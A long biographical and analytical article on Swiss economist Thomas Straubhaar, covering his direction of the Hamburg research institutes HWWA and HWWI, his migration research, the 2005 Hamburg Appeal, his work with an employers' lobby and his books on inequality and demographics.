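# Thomas Straubhaar: economist of migration, institute director, columnist and advocate of a basic income

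## From Bern to Hamburg: education, professorships and two research institutes

Thomas Straubhaar (born 2 August 1957) is a Swiss economist who specialises in migration and international economic relations. He held professorships in Hamburg from 1992, and from 1999 to 2014 he led two research institutes there, first the Hamburgisches Welt-Wirtschafts-Archiv (HWWA) and then its successor, the Hamburgisches WeltWirtschaftsInstitut (HWWI). The wider public in Germany and Switzerland knows him mainly as an advocate of a basic income, a regular state payment to everyone with no means test or duty to work. He published books in favour of it in 2017 and 2021.

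Straubhaar's posts partly explain how an economist of migration became famous for advocating a basic income. He wrote his theses on migration, but most of his early teaching was in economic policy, which includes taxes and the welfare state. As head of an institute that advised business and government, he also had to comment on whatever was in the news. His books and edited volumes deal with health insurance, ageing populations and shipping cycles as well as migration. He came to basic income as a question of economic policy, and describes it as a tax reform that would replace the many existing benefits with one payment.

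### Bern, Basel and the first chair in Hamburg

Straubhaar comes from Unterseen, a small town in the canton of Bern. He completed his economics degree at the University of Bern in 1981, with minors in operations research and mathematics, and stayed on as an assistant at its economics institute until 1989. He earned his doctorate in 1983 with a thesis on the money that migrant workers send home. His supervisor was Egon Tuchtfeldt, and the two later published a volume of studies on development economics.

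In 1986 he completed his habilitation, the post-doctoral qualification that German-speaking universities traditionally require for a professorship, with a thesis on the economics of international labour migration. While working as an assistant, he also did research at the University of California, Berkeley.

With a habilitation but no chair, he next held several short appointments. He taught on a postgraduate programme in international economic relations at Konstanz in 1989/90, lectured on economic policy at Basel from 1989 to 1992, and stood in for the holder of the chair of economic policy at Freiburg in 1991/92. In 1992 he became professor of economics at the Bundeswehr university in Hamburg, where German military officers study for academic degrees.

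Accounts differ on when Straubhaar left his Bundeswehr chair. Some have him moving to the University of Hamburg in 1999, but two library catalogue records, EconBiz's *Thomas Straubhaar* (economics) and IxTheo's *Straubhaar, Thomas 1957-* (theology), date the chair from 1992 to 2000. The records use identical wording, so they are probably not independent, but IxTheo lists the Bundeswehr university's own course catalogue among its sources, which makes 2000 the better date for the end of the chair. His new work in Hamburg still began in 1999, when he became president of HWWA, and the two posts may have overlapped for some months.

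### HWWA and the loss of its public funding

HWWA began in 1908 as the central office of the Hamburg Colonial Institute. Its first task was to supply merchants, scholars, the press and public authorities with information on economic and social conditions, above all overseas. HWWI, which presents the older institute's history as its own, calls HWWA the oldest economic research institute in Germany. But HWWI dates the growth of in-house research to 1945, so HWWA was mainly an archive for its first decades. Later it also advised on economic policy. From 1971 it occupied a building with room for up to 200 staff.

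The federal government and the states jointly funded HWWA. It belonged to the Leibniz-Gemeinschaft, an association of publicly funded research institutes and research services that had 84 members in 2005. The association's senate, whose members come from outside the institutes, reviews each institute at least every seven years and recommends whether its funding should continue.

HWWA was already in difficulty when Straubhaar took over. In 1996 the Wissenschaftsrat, which advises German governments on science policy, had reviewed the institute very critically. It recommended turning HWWA from a research institute into a service supplying economic information to economists, companies and policymakers. Hans-Eckart Scharrer ran HWWA as acting president for the next three years, until Straubhaar was appointed.

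Research remained prominent at HWWA under Straubhaar. It was one of the six institutes that wrote the joint economic forecast for Germany, and it published the spring 2003 edition, the Arbeitsgemeinschaft deutscher wirtschaftswissenschaftlicher Forschungsinstitute's *Die Lage der Weltwirtschaft und der deutschen Wirtschaft im Frühjahr 2003* (2003), in its own report series. The six institutes found that the escalation over Iraq had stalled the recovery once more. HWWA may also have been reorganised in these years. According to Europa-Kolleg Hamburg, one trade economist led a "research group" there until 1999 and a "research program" from 2000 to 2003, then worked in a "department" from 2004. This is only one person's CV, but the first change of title came just after Straubhaar arrived as president.

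EconBiz lists 185 titles under Straubhaar's name for 1999 to 2006 and 83 for 2007 to 2014. Twelve of his titles appeared in HWWA's discussion paper series.

When the Leibniz senate evaluated HWWA in 2003, it applied the tests that followed from the 1996 advice. It looked at whether the information services had a scientific basis, how well the infrastructure worked, and whether users wanted the products and would pay for them. The Leibniz-Gemeinschaft's *Leibniz-Senat verabschiedet positive Förderempfehlungen zu drei Leibniz-Instituten* (2005) reports that HWWA was not making the central contribution to economic information that the senate expected, and that the reviewers saw no plan for making one. The quality of its research had improved, though.

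To try to save the research, the senate provisionally recommended in 2004, among other things, examining whether parts of HWWA could move to the Institut für Weltwirtschaft, a larger economics institute in Kiel. On 15 June 2005 it decided against this because the Kiel institute faced its own reorganisation, which a merger would have made harder. It advised the governments to stop funding HWWA as an independent institution, the first time a poor evaluation had led it to give such advice about a Leibniz institute. The library was to go to the Zentralbibliothek für Wirtschaftswissenschaften, the national economics library in Kiel. The future of the periodical archives remained undecided.

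The Leibniz senate made its final recommendation on HWWA in 2005, but it could only advise, and the federal and state governments decided on funding. HWWA closed on 31 December 2006. HWWI's history simplifies these events by saying that the senate dissolved HWWA in 2004.

It is hard to judge how far Straubhaar was responsible. He had about four years between his appointment and the evaluation, and the institute had already spent three years under an acting president. But the reviewers specifically complained that HWWA had improved its research when its task was to improve its service. An economist with his publication record may well have preferred that emphasis. The improvement in research did not help the institute in 2005, but he could carry it over into a successor institute.

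### HWWI: a private institute with two owners

HWWI started work in 2005, more than a year before HWWA closed, and Straubhaar headed both institutes during the overlap. According to HWWI, the new institute was his initiative. It took over the work of HWWA's research department and continued its consulting, but did not take on the job of running a national information service, which had led to HWWA's closure.

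HWWI also differed from the old institute in its ownership and funding. It is a non-profit limited company, and in Straubhaar's time the University of Hamburg and the Hamburg Chamber of Commerce each owned half of it. Well-known Hamburg companies supported the foundation. A society of friends dating from 1949 moved from the old institute to the new one. Its members (companies, institutions and individuals) support the institute through fees and donations, according to HWWI's *Promote in Hamburg*.

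The new institute was much smaller. Devex's *Hamburgisches WeltWirtschafts Institut*, a profile from the years of joint ownership, lists it as having 26 to 50 staff. Its fields still ranged from migration and demography to energy, health, sport, property markets, shipping and aerospace. Companies, associations or cities might want to commission studies on many of these subjects.

As scientific director, Straubhaar expanded the institute beyond Hamburg. HWWI opened an office in Erfurt, the capital of Thuringia, in February 2007. Three months later he helped found the Wilhelm Röpke Institute there, which studies the liberal German economist's legacy. The Erfurt office has since closed. In 2010 HWWI opened a branch in Bremen in cooperation with the university there. EconBiz lists seventeen of his titles in HWWI's policy paper series, more than in any other series. The institute's study of a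 basic income also dates from his time as director.

Alongside this post, he was a director of the Europa-Kolleg, a Hamburg institute for research on European integration, and from 2008 to 2011 he sat on the expert council on integration and migration that a group of German foundations had set up. He has also been a trustee of the Körber Foundation and the Friedrich Naumann Foundation, a member of the German academy of engineering sciences, and an "ambassador" for the Initiative Neue Soziale Marktwirtschaft, an employers' lobby group.

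### Washington, 2010

In 2009 the ZEIT-Stiftung, a Hamburg foundation, awarded Straubhaar its Helmut Schmidt Fellowship, which took him to the Transatlantic Academy in Washington, a research centre where European and North American fellows worked together on one theme a year. The theme during his fellowship was Turkey and its neighbours. NORFACE's *Thomas Straubhaar*, a profile from a European migration research programme in which he took part, gives the planned dates of the fellowship as February to August 2010.

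He remained director of HWWI and used its publications to argue a case. Straubhaar and Annen (2010), in *HWWI Standpunkt 133*, pointed out that the European Union had laid down clearly when a country was ready to join. The conditions were democracy, the rule of law, human rights, protection of minorities, a competitive market economy and the adoption of existing EU law. Religion was not among them, they wrote, although it now weighed on the debate about Turkey. (Niels Annen was then a fellow at the German Marshall Fund in Washington.)

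In June the Transatlantic Academy published the group's joint report on Turkey, its neighbours and the West, *Getting to Zero*. Straubhaar helped present it at HWWI in Hamburg. He called there for Turkey to join the EU quickly, arguing that its stability mattered greatly to the whole region, according to the ZEIT-Stiftung's *Plädoyer für einen raschen EU-Beitritt der Türkei* (2010).

### Resignation and return to the university

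On 22 August 2013 the University of Hamburg announced that Straubhaar would give up the directorship. He wanted more time for his own academic research and the freedom to spend a longer period abroad. The owners thanked him for making HWWI a successful and respected institute between university and business. They said they regretted his decision but understood his wish to leave while things were going well.

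The announcement gave two dates for his departure: the end of 2014 in the English headline and September 2014 in the German text. The German text was right, or nearly so. Universität Hamburg confirmed in a later statement, *Universität begrüßt Übernahme des HWWI durch die Handelskammer* (2016), that he had left in August 2014 at his own request and returned to work as a professor.

He has since retired from that post as well. The University of Hamburg's economics department lists him among its emeriti on a page last updated in July 2024, although some biographical notes still describe him as an active professor and EconBiz still lists him as director of HWWI.

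### HWWI without Straubhaar, and the question of commissioned work

In its 2016 statement, the university also explained why it was selling its half of HWWI to the Chamber of Commerce. It said the institute had moved clearly towards commissioned applied research after Straubhaar and the commercial managing director left. One reason was that HWWI had not raised enough money from Hamburg's businesses since his departure that was untied to particular projects, and basic research is impossible without such funding. The university's own economists were concentrating on basic research, so it would not second another of them as director. It also did not want to spend public money on what it regarded as business consulting.

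The Chamber has been HWWI's sole owner since 1 October 2016. Two months later, the Helmut-Schmidt-Universität, the Bundeswehr university where Straubhaar had held his first chair, became the institute's academic partner (Helmut-Schmidt-Universität, 2016). Michael Berlemann became scientific director in 2022, when, according to Hamburg Business' *Hamburg Institute of International Economics realigns strategically* (2022), the institute decided to focus more on northern Germany's economy.

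HWWI does not accept that its funding compromises it. It describes itself as an independent, privately financed institute that receives no state money. Its *Mission Statement* adds that the Helmut Schmidt University is responsible for its scientific direction. The institute has presented its commissioned studies as a strength. For *Insights 4*, an issue of its magazine, it asked selected clients what they had gained from working with it, to show that its studies yield practical knowledge.

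This answers only part of the concern. An institute can be free of the state and still depend on the companies that order its studies, and satisfied clients are not evidence that the findings would have been the same without them. An academic partner with a say over the science is a better safeguard. The university's account also needs some caution, because the university was justifying a sale and HWWI had done consulting from the start, with the university as half-owner. The balance seems to have changed after 2014. Straubhaar had apparently persuaded Hamburg's businesses to give money without ordering a study in return, and his successors found that harder.

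## Research on migration: why people move, why most stay, and who gains

Straubhaar's research on migration began with workers who left southern Europe and Turkey for jobs further north. He later asked why so few people move at all, a question economists had studied less. Throughout, he held that free movement generally benefits the migrants, the countries they leave and the countries they enter. He also recognized that some people in both the countries of origin and the destination countries lose out, and by 2000 he was proposing a fee on migration to address their losses.

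### Money sent home

Straubhaar's dissertation, *Arbeitskräftewanderung und Zahlungsbilanz* (1983), examined how the money migrant workers sent home affected the balance of payments of Greece, Portugal, Spain and Turkey. A country that imports more than it exports needs foreign currency to cover the difference. Remittances supply it and, unlike foreign loans, require no interest or repayment. Between 1960 and 1981, they covered about 80% of Turkey's trade deficit, according to *Causes and Consequences of the Downturn in Financial Remittances to Turkey* (Bettin, Paçacı Elitok and Straubhaar, 2012).

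A better balance of payments does not necessarily make a country more productive. In *Migrants' remittances and economic activity* (1985), Straubhaar argued that how people used the money mattered as well as the amount. He estimated how much remittances had added to output, consumption, saving and imports in the four countries and Italy. By his calculations, people spent 65 to 75% of extra income on consumption and 10 to 20% on imports, and saved another 10 to 20%.

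Later work on Turkey is broadly consistent with this. *Macroeconomic Impact of Remittances on Output Growth* (Tansel and Yaşar, 2010) used a model of the whole Turkish economy and found that remittances raised consumption, imports and income, though these effects gradually faded. The effect on investment wore off in the second year, so remittances helped Turkish households more than they expanded the country's capacity to produce.

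Governments tried to attract more of the money migrants send home by offering them better exchange rates or higher interest on foreign currency deposits. Straubhaar tested these incentives using Turkish data from 1963 to 1982 and found that they had no significant effect, while the prospect of political stability mattered much more.

Remittances to Turkey fell sharply after 1998. They had once been four to six times as large as foreign direct investment. By the late 2000s they were one sixth of it, according to Bettin and colleagues, partly because investment had risen steeply. Official figures also leave out the cash and goods that migrants carry home. The chapter cites an estimate that unrecorded remittances may have reached six billion dollars, against about 1.2 billion recorded. Some of the apparent fall may therefore reflect a change in how migrants sent money.

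### Demand in the receiving country

Straubhaar's habilitation thesis, published as *On the economics of international labor migration* (1988), covered the same five countries of origin. He had already set out its central argument in a journal article, *The causes of international labor migrations* (1986). He found that differences in wages and job prospects between two places, economists' usual explanation for migration, explained moves within a country and within a common market, but not other international migration.

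He attributed the difference to immigration controls. Where wages abroad are much higher, more people want to move than the receiving country will admit. A further rise in the wage gap then increases the number waiting but not the number admitted, which depends on how many workers the receiving country wants. Inside a common market, nobody has to wait for admission, so wages and job prospects again influence how many people move.

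Straubhaar's demand theory fits the recruitment of "guest workers", when governments admitted people to fill particular jobs. It fits migrants who enter by other routes less well, as he later recognised. By 2000 he was describing family reunification, asylum and illegal entry as "supply-driven" migration, which national rules could not control in the same way. He also thought such migration sustained itself, because settled migrants made it easier for others to follow.

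### Why most people stay

Few people moved between the richer and poorer regions of Europe's common market, though many should have if wage gaps explain migration. This became a practical problem with the euro, because a country in the currency union could no longer devalue in a slump. Workers leaving a depressed region would have eased the adjustment, as they did in the United States, where about 65 workers moved away for every 100 jobs a state lost.

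Straubhaar developed his explanation with Peter A. Fischer, a Swiss economist who became economics editor of the *Neue Zürcher Zeitung*, and two geographers at Umeå University in Sweden. Fischer, Holm and colleagues (2000), in *Why do People Stay?*, called it the insider advantage approach. People who stay in one place build up knowledge and relationships that are worth something only there. The authors distinguished advantages at work from advantages in the rest of life:

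- at work, these include skills that only one firm needs, knowledge of local customers, and useful political or business contacts;
- outside work, they range from knowing the local housing market or a good cheap restaurant to having friends and belonging to clubs.

A person who leaves loses most of this and has to start again. Each year people spend in a place adds to what they would lose by leaving, so the longer they stay, the less likely they should be to go. Staying can therefore be rational even when average wages are higher elsewhere.

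In the formal model, a person living in place *i* stays rather than moving to place *j* if

μᵢ + Wᵢ + Lᵢ + εᵢ > μⱼ + Wⱼ + Lⱼ + εⱼ − cᵢⱼ

Here μ stands for fixed qualities of the place, such as its natural surroundings. W is the benefit the person expects from work there, L the benefit from life outside work, ε a random element and c the direct cost of moving. Insider advantages raise W and L at home but not elsewhere.

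The authors tested the idea on Swedish registers covering the whole population of more than nine million. They divided Sweden into 108 labour market regions and estimated how likely a person was to stay in the same one during 1994. The sample contained 286,356 people aged 19 to 64 who had lived in their region for at least a year.

About 15% of the population changed address in 1994, but only 2.3% moved to another labour market region. About one fifth of those who had moved a year earlier moved again, compared with fewer than one in 200 of those who had stayed for ten years. Age and family explain some of this gap, but length of stay still mattered after allowing for both. Two or three more months in a region had the same effect as another year with the same employer, which suggests that life outside work does more than a job to keep people where they are.

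The size of the effect depended heavily on the person:

| Typical person | Effect of ten years' residence rather than one |
|---|---|
| Single, 24, recently unemployed and back in education | Probability of staying rises from 71% to 88% |
| Married, 40, low-skilled, with two children and a house | Probability of staying rises by half a percentage point |

A working partner also made a large difference. An unemployed 25-year-old whose partner earned 80,000 kronor a year was about as likely to stay as a single person of the same age with a job.

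Regional economic conditions explained surprisingly little about who left. Average income from work was 40% lower in the poorest region than in the richest, yet neither income differences between neighbouring regions nor vacancy rates had a significant effect.

These results could also arise because restless people leave early, so that those who remain after ten years are people who never wanted to move. Fischer and colleagues acknowledged that data on a single year's moves could not rule this out. They argued that such sorting was probably minor, because previous moves predicted little and length of stay still mattered among people who had just divorced. These checks help, but people who divorce also differ in how settled they are. The size of the insider effect therefore remains uncertain, though its direction is plausible.

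The authors also accepted that their approach could be read as a more explicit account of ordinary moving costs. Economists still debate how to explain immobility. *New Developments in Understanding Why People Don't Move* (2026) compares three frameworks, including the moving costs model.

### Forty years of the Nordic labour market

The Nordic common labour market also made it possible to test ideas about migration across national borders. It has existed since 1954 and grew out of Sweden's efforts in the 1940s to find workers for its booming industry, according to Nordregio's *The Common Nordic Labour Market 70 Years and Beyond* (2024). Straubhaar and Fischer's *Ökonomische Integration und Migration in einem Gemeinsamen Markt* (1994) examines the market's first forty years in Denmark, Finland, Norway and Sweden.

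Opening the borders between the Nordic countries did not set off a mass movement. According to Nordic Labour Journal's *The story of the common Nordic labour market*, the common market had no great effect in its early years. Many Finns later went to Sweden, where incomes were higher and jobs plentiful, but migration declined in the 1970s, and the income gap narrowed. Even now, far fewer people move or commute between the Nordic countries than within them.

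This history supports Straubhaar's view that most people stay even when they are free to go. But it also shows that large income differences can matter a great deal when jobs are available, which one would not expect from the Swedish regional data. Some of the remaining obstacles, such as the tax legislation and language barriers Nordregio mentions, are more ordinary than insider advantages.

Straubhaar nevertheless concluded that fears of mass migration from poor countries were greatly exaggerated, and he expected only modest flows from eastern Europe once the EU expanded. The Swedish study only weakly supports these forecasts, because income gaps between countries can be far wider than those between Swedish regions. Migrant communities can also reduce what a newcomer loses by moving. Straubhaar gave the example of an Anatolian cook, who would have to start as a dishwasher in a Bavarian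 inn but could do almost the same job as before in an Anatolian restaurant in Berlin. As such communities grow, staying at home may become less attractive.

### Who gains, and whether immigrants pay their way

Straubhaar's account of who gains and who loses from migration starts from standard trade theory. Migration moves labour from places where it is plentiful to places where it is scarce, which raises total output. In the receiving country, owners of capital gain, and so do workers whose skills complement those of the immigrants. Workers who compete with the immigrants may face lower wages or lose their jobs. The winners could in theory compensate the losers and still be better off, but Straubhaar accepted that this was little comfort to an industrial worker in the Ruhr.

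Straubhaar also studied immigration and public finances in Switzerland, partly with René Weber. EconPapers' *Details about Thomas Straubhaar, Sr* lists three studies of immigration and the Swiss transfer system, from 1993, 1994 and 1996. A related 1993 article used the 1990 Swiss consumption survey to examine the make-up of the immigrant population.

The 1994 study was a cross-section analysis of "budget incidence", which compares what a group pays in taxes and contributions with what it receives in benefits and public services at one point in time. It can show who is subsidising whom in a given year, but not what immigrants will pay and receive over their lives. This matters because a worker who contributes at 30 may draw a pension at 70.

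Citing his 1994 Swiss study with Weber, Straubhaar wrote in 2000 that the empirical results were "not clear-cut at all". The balance changed with the business cycle, with policy and with whom a country admitted, since younger and better-educated immigrants contributed more. A surplus or deficit measured in one country is therefore a poor guide to the balance in another, or even to that of the next group of arrivals in the same country.

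### A trade agreement for people

In his first years at HWWA, Straubhaar made his most ambitious proposal, an international agreement on migration (Straubhaar, 2000, *Why Do We Need a General Agreement on Movements of People (GAMP)?*). It would be the equivalent of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), which covered trade in goods and was later absorbed into the World Trade Organization, and of a similar agreement on services. GAMP's main aim was to make free entry and exit the general rule.

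He thought national policies could not achieve this because governments want opposite things. Poorer countries want their unemployed to leave and their best-qualified people to stay, while richer countries want to admit the skilled and keep out the unskilled. When richer countries close the legal route, people come as asylum seekers, through family reunification or illegally.

Completely free movement would cause problems of its own. A country that pays to train a doctor loses that investment when the doctor emigrates, and the hospital the doctor leaves may no longer function. Skilled people may also gather in places that are already rich, so that poor regions fall further behind. In the receiving country, newcomers may crowd social housing or other public services.

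Straubhaar explained the last point by comparing a state to a club. A club should admit a new member if that person's contribution exceeds the extra cost to existing members. He argued that voters apply roughly this test when they oppose unrestricted immigration.

The agreement would have two parts. The political part, on flight and expulsion, would establish a right to remain in one's own country, hold governments responsible when bad rule drives people out, and guarantee shelter from persecution and war. Countries would also have to let their people return. The economic part would introduce a migration fee. A charge on exit would offset the loss of skilled workers, and a charge on entry would compensate residents of the receiving country for crowding. The fee was meant to make migrants take these effects into account, not to raise revenue.

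The fee is the most difficult part of the plan to defend. Setting it would require calculating the cost that each kind of migrant imposes, but Straubhaar himself found the fiscal evidence unclear even on whether migrants were a net cost or a net gain to public finances. He acknowledged that, by the logic of the club, a country should pay some newcomers to come. A high fee would also keep out poor people who have the most to gain from moving, and could encourage the illegal entry that the agreement was meant to reduce.

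The case for an exit charge depends partly on whether skilled emigrants make up for their departure by sending money home. Bettin and colleagues noted a suggestion that better-educated migrants send home a smaller share of their income, but they found little research on this. If true, the suggestion would strengthen the case for a charge.

Straubhaar also recognised a political obstacle, since governments regard decisions about entry and citizenship as central to their sovereignty. They had accepted limits on tariffs because exporters gained from access to foreign markets. A rich country has less to gain from a bargain over migration, since it can already admit the skilled workers it wants. Governments have not adopted his proposed agreement. He returned to the subject in his book *Migration im 21. Jahrhundert* (2002).

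### Immigration to Germany

In the German debate, Straubhaar argued for more immigration and clearer rules. In 2000 he argued that a German law would not be enough without a new European migration policy. In 2002, when the government was planning an immigration act, he published the article "Mehr Mut zur Zuwanderung" ("more courage on immigration"). According to its subtitle, the labour market provisions missed their own target.

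Straubhaar returned to both national and European policy in 2015, as large numbers of refugees were arriving in Germany. That year he published "Wieso ein Einwanderungsgesetz?" ("Why an immigration law?") in the economic policy journal *Wirtschaftsdienst* and "Towards a European Refugee Policy" in its English-language counterpart, *Intereconomics*. His 2016 article on migration policy in theory and practice is the latest on immigration in the EconPapers list, which runs to 2018.

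His basic income plan includes a waiting period for new immigrants. This fits his comparison of the state to a club, in which people who are free to join do not necessarily receive every benefit on the first day.

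## The case for market reform, in appeals, books and columns for Die Welt

Straubhaar also argued for freer markets within Germany, often in writing for the general public. In 2004 the Ludwig Erhard Foundation, named after the post-war economics minister who promised "Wohlstand für alle" ("prosperity for all"), gave him its prize for economic journalism.

Unemployment was Germany's main economic problem in 2005, averaging almost 4.9 million people. That March, Straubhaar joined the economists Michael Hüther and Klaus F. Zimmermann in proposing a short programme for growth. According to DIW Berlin's *Drei Punkte für mehr Wachstum* (2005), they accepted that large structural reforms would take time and chose measures that the government could introduce from 1 July.

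### The Hamburg Appeal

Before the federal election of September 2005, Straubhaar and two colleagues at the University of Hamburg, Bernd Lucke and Michael Funke, issued the Hamburg Appeal. HWWI distributed it as a special issue of its newsletter. (Lucke later co-founded the party Alternative für Deutschland, in 2013, and left it in 2015.)

In the *Hamburger Appell*, the economists Funke, Lucke and Straubhaar opposed the idea that the government could end Germany's weak growth by raising demand at home, calling it "false and dangerous". They argued that Germans spend part of any extra income on imports, that profits create demand just as wages do, and that even savings finance the spending of whoever borrows them. In their view, moving money from one group to another therefore changes what people buy but hardly raises the total.

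The usual Keynesian objection to the argument about savings is that in a slump, companies may not want to borrow what households save, so the state should borrow instead. The appeal countered that people expect higher taxes when public debt grows, and so spend more cautiously.

Funke and colleagues saw labour costs as the key to growth. The job market could improve, they wrote, "only through lower pay for those who already earn little". They reasoned that millions of people, most of them low-skilled, had found no work at prevailing wages for decades. They blamed unions and employers for wage agreements that had priced these people out of work. Competition from eastern Europe and Asia would soon affect better-qualified workers too, and force them at least into extreme wage restraint.

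The welfare state made the problem worse, in their view, because it mostly paid people for not working. Suppose, for illustration, that someone receives €800 a month in benefits and would lose all of it by taking a job that pays €750. The job is not worth accepting. If the state instead adds €300 to the wage, the job brings in €1,050 and the employer can fill it. The appeal therefore called for a switch from benefits that replace wages to benefits that top them up.

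The wage subsidies were to compensate low earners only "to a certain extent". Workers could soften the loss further by working longer hours, taking less holiday or making more effort. The other demands included:

- cuts in every area of public spending, including social insurance;
- more diligence and stricter standards in education, which the authors thought could achieve a great deal without more money;
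- fewer state restrictions on research into new technologies.

They cited Britain, Finland and Ireland as countries that had adapted successfully. Ireland turned out to be a poor example, because its banks collapsed in 2008 and it needed international rescue loans in 2010.

HWWI's list of supporters, *Unterzeichner des „Hamburger Appells“*, contains 243 names, including the three initiators. The signatories include Hans-Werner Sinn, then head of the ifo institute in Munich, and Clemens Fuest, who later succeeded him. Lars Feld and Monika Schnitzer, who both later chaired the German Council of Economic Experts, also signed. The appeal was therefore close to the mainstream of German academic economics in 2005, although some signatories may not have agreed with all eleven points.

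### Opposition to the appeal, and what happened to jobs

Opponents thought low wages were part of the problem. The Arbeitsgruppe Alternative Wirtschaftspolitik, a group of left-wing economists that publishes an annual reply to the government's economic advisers, noted that unemployment in 2005 was the highest in more than fifty years. It saw income distribution as the central issue and estimated that Germany was short of about eight million jobs. Other economists denied that Germany had a competitiveness problem, since its exporters were doing well.

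Flassbeck and Spiecker (2005) argued that Germany was pushing other euro countries into external deficits by lowering its wages relative to productivity and to wages in those countries. They expected this to destroy the monetary union in the medium term. The union survived, but the warning had some substance, since several of the deficit countries fell into a severe debt crisis from 2010.

The most hostile criticism of the appeal came much later, when Lucke returned to teaching in Hamburg. In hlz (2019), the magazine of the Hamburg education union, student councils at the university called the appeal neoliberal propaganda and put the number of signatories at over 250. They accused its authors of defending business interests by blaming workers for the crisis. They also wanted higher public investment and an economics degree that included Keynes and Marx. The councils mainly criticised Lucke's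 politics and did not examine whether lower pay would have created jobs.

The evidence on that question is mixed. Unemployment fell by almost two million between 2005 and 2011, while Germany had a large low-wage sector, as one would expect from the appeal. But economists still disagree about how much wage restraint, the welfare reforms of 2003 to 2005 and strong exports each contributed to the fall.

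In March 2008 Straubhaar and six other heads of research institutes issued a joint appeal against a minimum wage. Blum, Hüther and colleagues (2008) objected in particular to a bill that would extend collective wage agreements to companies that had not joined them, even where those agreements covered less than half of an industry's employees. They argued that a minority could then set wages for the majority, and that the bill would open the way for the state to dictate pay.

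Germany nevertheless introduced a general minimum wage of €8.50 an hour in January 2015. Unemployment fell from about 2.9 million in 2014 to under 2.3 million in 2019, although the reasoning in the Hamburg Appeal implied that raising the lowest wages would increase it. A growing economy helped, and some small jobs disappeared, but the job market could improve while the lowest-paid earned more.

### Ambassador for an employers' campaign

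Straubhaar was an "ambassador" for the Initiative Neue Soziale Marktwirtschaft (INSM), which began in autumn 2000. Employers' associations in the metal and electrical industries still fund it (INSM, 2026). INSM's *Stimmen der Sozialen Marktwirtschaft* (2011) lists him among the ambassadors and describes their work as voluntary. They argue for market principles in books and brochures and at events, alongside the initiative's advertisements.

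According to the political scientist Rudolf Speth (2004), in *Die politischen Strategien der Initiative Neue Soziale Marktwirtschaft*, the employers' association Gesamtmetall gave the initiative about €10 million a year and wanted a more business-friendly climate in society. The advertising agency Scholz & Friends devised the campaign, including the idea of using ambassadors, and had about 40 people working on it. The agency looked for prominent people who already agreed with the general message, and chose them from business, academia and nearly all the parties.

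The criticism is that such a campaign makes an interest group's views look like the independent judgement of many experts. Speth also thought that INSM blurred the line between public relations and journalism by supplying guests for talk shows and forming partnerships with newspapers and magazines. Speth's own publisher, the Hans-Böckler-Stiftung, was not neutral, since it belongs to the German trade union federation.

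Straubhaar did more than lend INSM his name. While he was director of HWWI, INSM commissioned studies from the institute, and he presented them at the initiative's events. He did this openly, and both a note under his INSM blog post *Vollbeschäftigung ist keine Utopie* and the title page of his 2013 presentation name the client. Readers can therefore allow for INSM's interest, but INSM still chose the questions and decided which answers to advertise.

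There is little sign that the employers told Straubhaar what to think. Speth reports that INSM was supposed to comment on everything except collective bargaining, which was Gesamtmetall's own business. Straubhaar had no such restriction, and the Hamburg Appeal blamed both employers and unions for the wages they had agreed. The employers' associations also did not adopt his position on basic income. The tie more likely gave his views on jobs and taxes a far larger audience than those on which he and the employers differed.

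He also has a more conventional link to the Friedrich Naumann Foundation, which is close to the FDP, Germany's liberal party. Besides sitting on its board of trustees, he has served as one of its liaison lecturers, the academics who look after its scholarship holders. This link indicates his political leanings but does not raise the same question about commissioned research.

### A forecast of full employment

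One of the INSM studies contained a forecast that can now be checked. In May 2011 the initiative's managing director, Hubertus Pellengahr, introduced Straubhaar and his HWWI colleague Michael Bräuninger at a press conference in Berlin. They had examined whether full employment was possible in Germany, and Pellengahr (2011) announced in *Statement von Hubertus Pellengahr* that the answer was "yes". INSM (2011) gave a timeframe of three years in the headline of its press release.

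Straubhaar put it a little more carefully in HWWI's *Vollbeschäftigung ist möglich!* (2011), writing that full employment could become reality "in a few years". Almost 41 million people had jobs, more than ever in reunited Germany, even though pessimists had always feared that globalisation would move work to cheaper countries.

The remedies were also milder than those of 2005. In his blog post he pointed out that single parents were at particular risk of long-term unemployment, although they were better qualified on average than the long-term unemployed as a whole. He wanted more childcare and jobs with more flexible hours and locations.

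| Forecast from 2011 | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Unemployment below three million on average in 2011 | Correct, at just under three million |
| Full employment in three years | Wrong on any usual definition: 2.9 million unemployed in 2014, or 6.7% |

The first forecast, in the summary by Straubhaar and Bräuninger (2011), *Wege zur Vollbeschäftigung*, was fairly safe, because unemployment had already dipped below three million in October 2010. The second was too optimistic. The unemployment rate was still 5% in 2019, the best year of the following decade, and the number of unemployed passed three million again in August 2025. Straubhaar was right that the old mass unemployment was ending, when many Germans still doubted it, but he expected the improvement to go faster and further than it did.

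### Three books: inequality, ageing and optimism

In 2009 Straubhaar and Michael Hüther, the director of the employer-funded Institut der deutschen Wirtschaft in Cologne, published *Die gefühlte Ungerechtigkeit* ("The injustice we feel"). The book's thesis, given in its subtitle, is that we have to put up with inequality if we want freedom. People who are free to choose their work, to save or to start a business will end up with different incomes. To make incomes equal, a state has to interfere with those choices or take away much of what people gain from them.

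This is a good argument against complete equality, which few people in Germany were demanding. It does not show how much inequality freedom requires, and market economies differ widely in how unequal they are. Someone with very little money also has fewer real choices, so some redistribution can increase freedom. The sense of injustice also had a factual basis, since income inequality in Germany had risen noticeably between the late 1990s and the mid-2000s.

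In *Der Untergang ist abgesagt* ("The downfall is cancelled", 2016), a book against what its subtitle calls the myths of demographic change, Straubhaar rejected the common belief that an ageing population condemns Germany to decline. He had sounded more worried three years earlier, when he and Boll presented another HWWI study for INSM. Their presentation, *Ungenutzte Arbeitskräftepotentiale in Deutschland* (Straubhaar and Boll, 2013), attributed the shortage of skilled workers to the shrinking and ageing population. The study, by Kloss, Puckelwald and colleagues, cited a projection that the population would fall from 81.8 million in 2011 to 64.7 million in 2060.

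The two positions are compatible. The 2013 study looked at seven groups of people whose abilities the economy was not fully using, and Straubhaar presented their employment as an addition to immigration, not a substitute for it. If more of them work, the number of workers falls more slowly than the number of people of working age. Higher productivity can also make up for a smaller workforce. If the workforce shrinks by 0.5% a year while output per worker rises by 1% a year, total output is still about 10% higher after twenty years.

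So far the population has not shrunk as projected, mainly because of immigration, including many refugees from Syria and Ukraine. In the mid-2020s it was about 83.5 million. This supports Straubhaar's view that demographic projections need not come true, although it is too early to judge those for 2060.

Pensions are a more serious problem for his optimism. German state pensions generally rise with wages, so when workers become more productive and earn more, pensioners receive more too. Growth therefore does not by itself reduce the share of wages that fewer workers must pay to support more pensioners. That share falls only if people retire later, pensions rise more slowly than wages, or the money comes from elsewhere.

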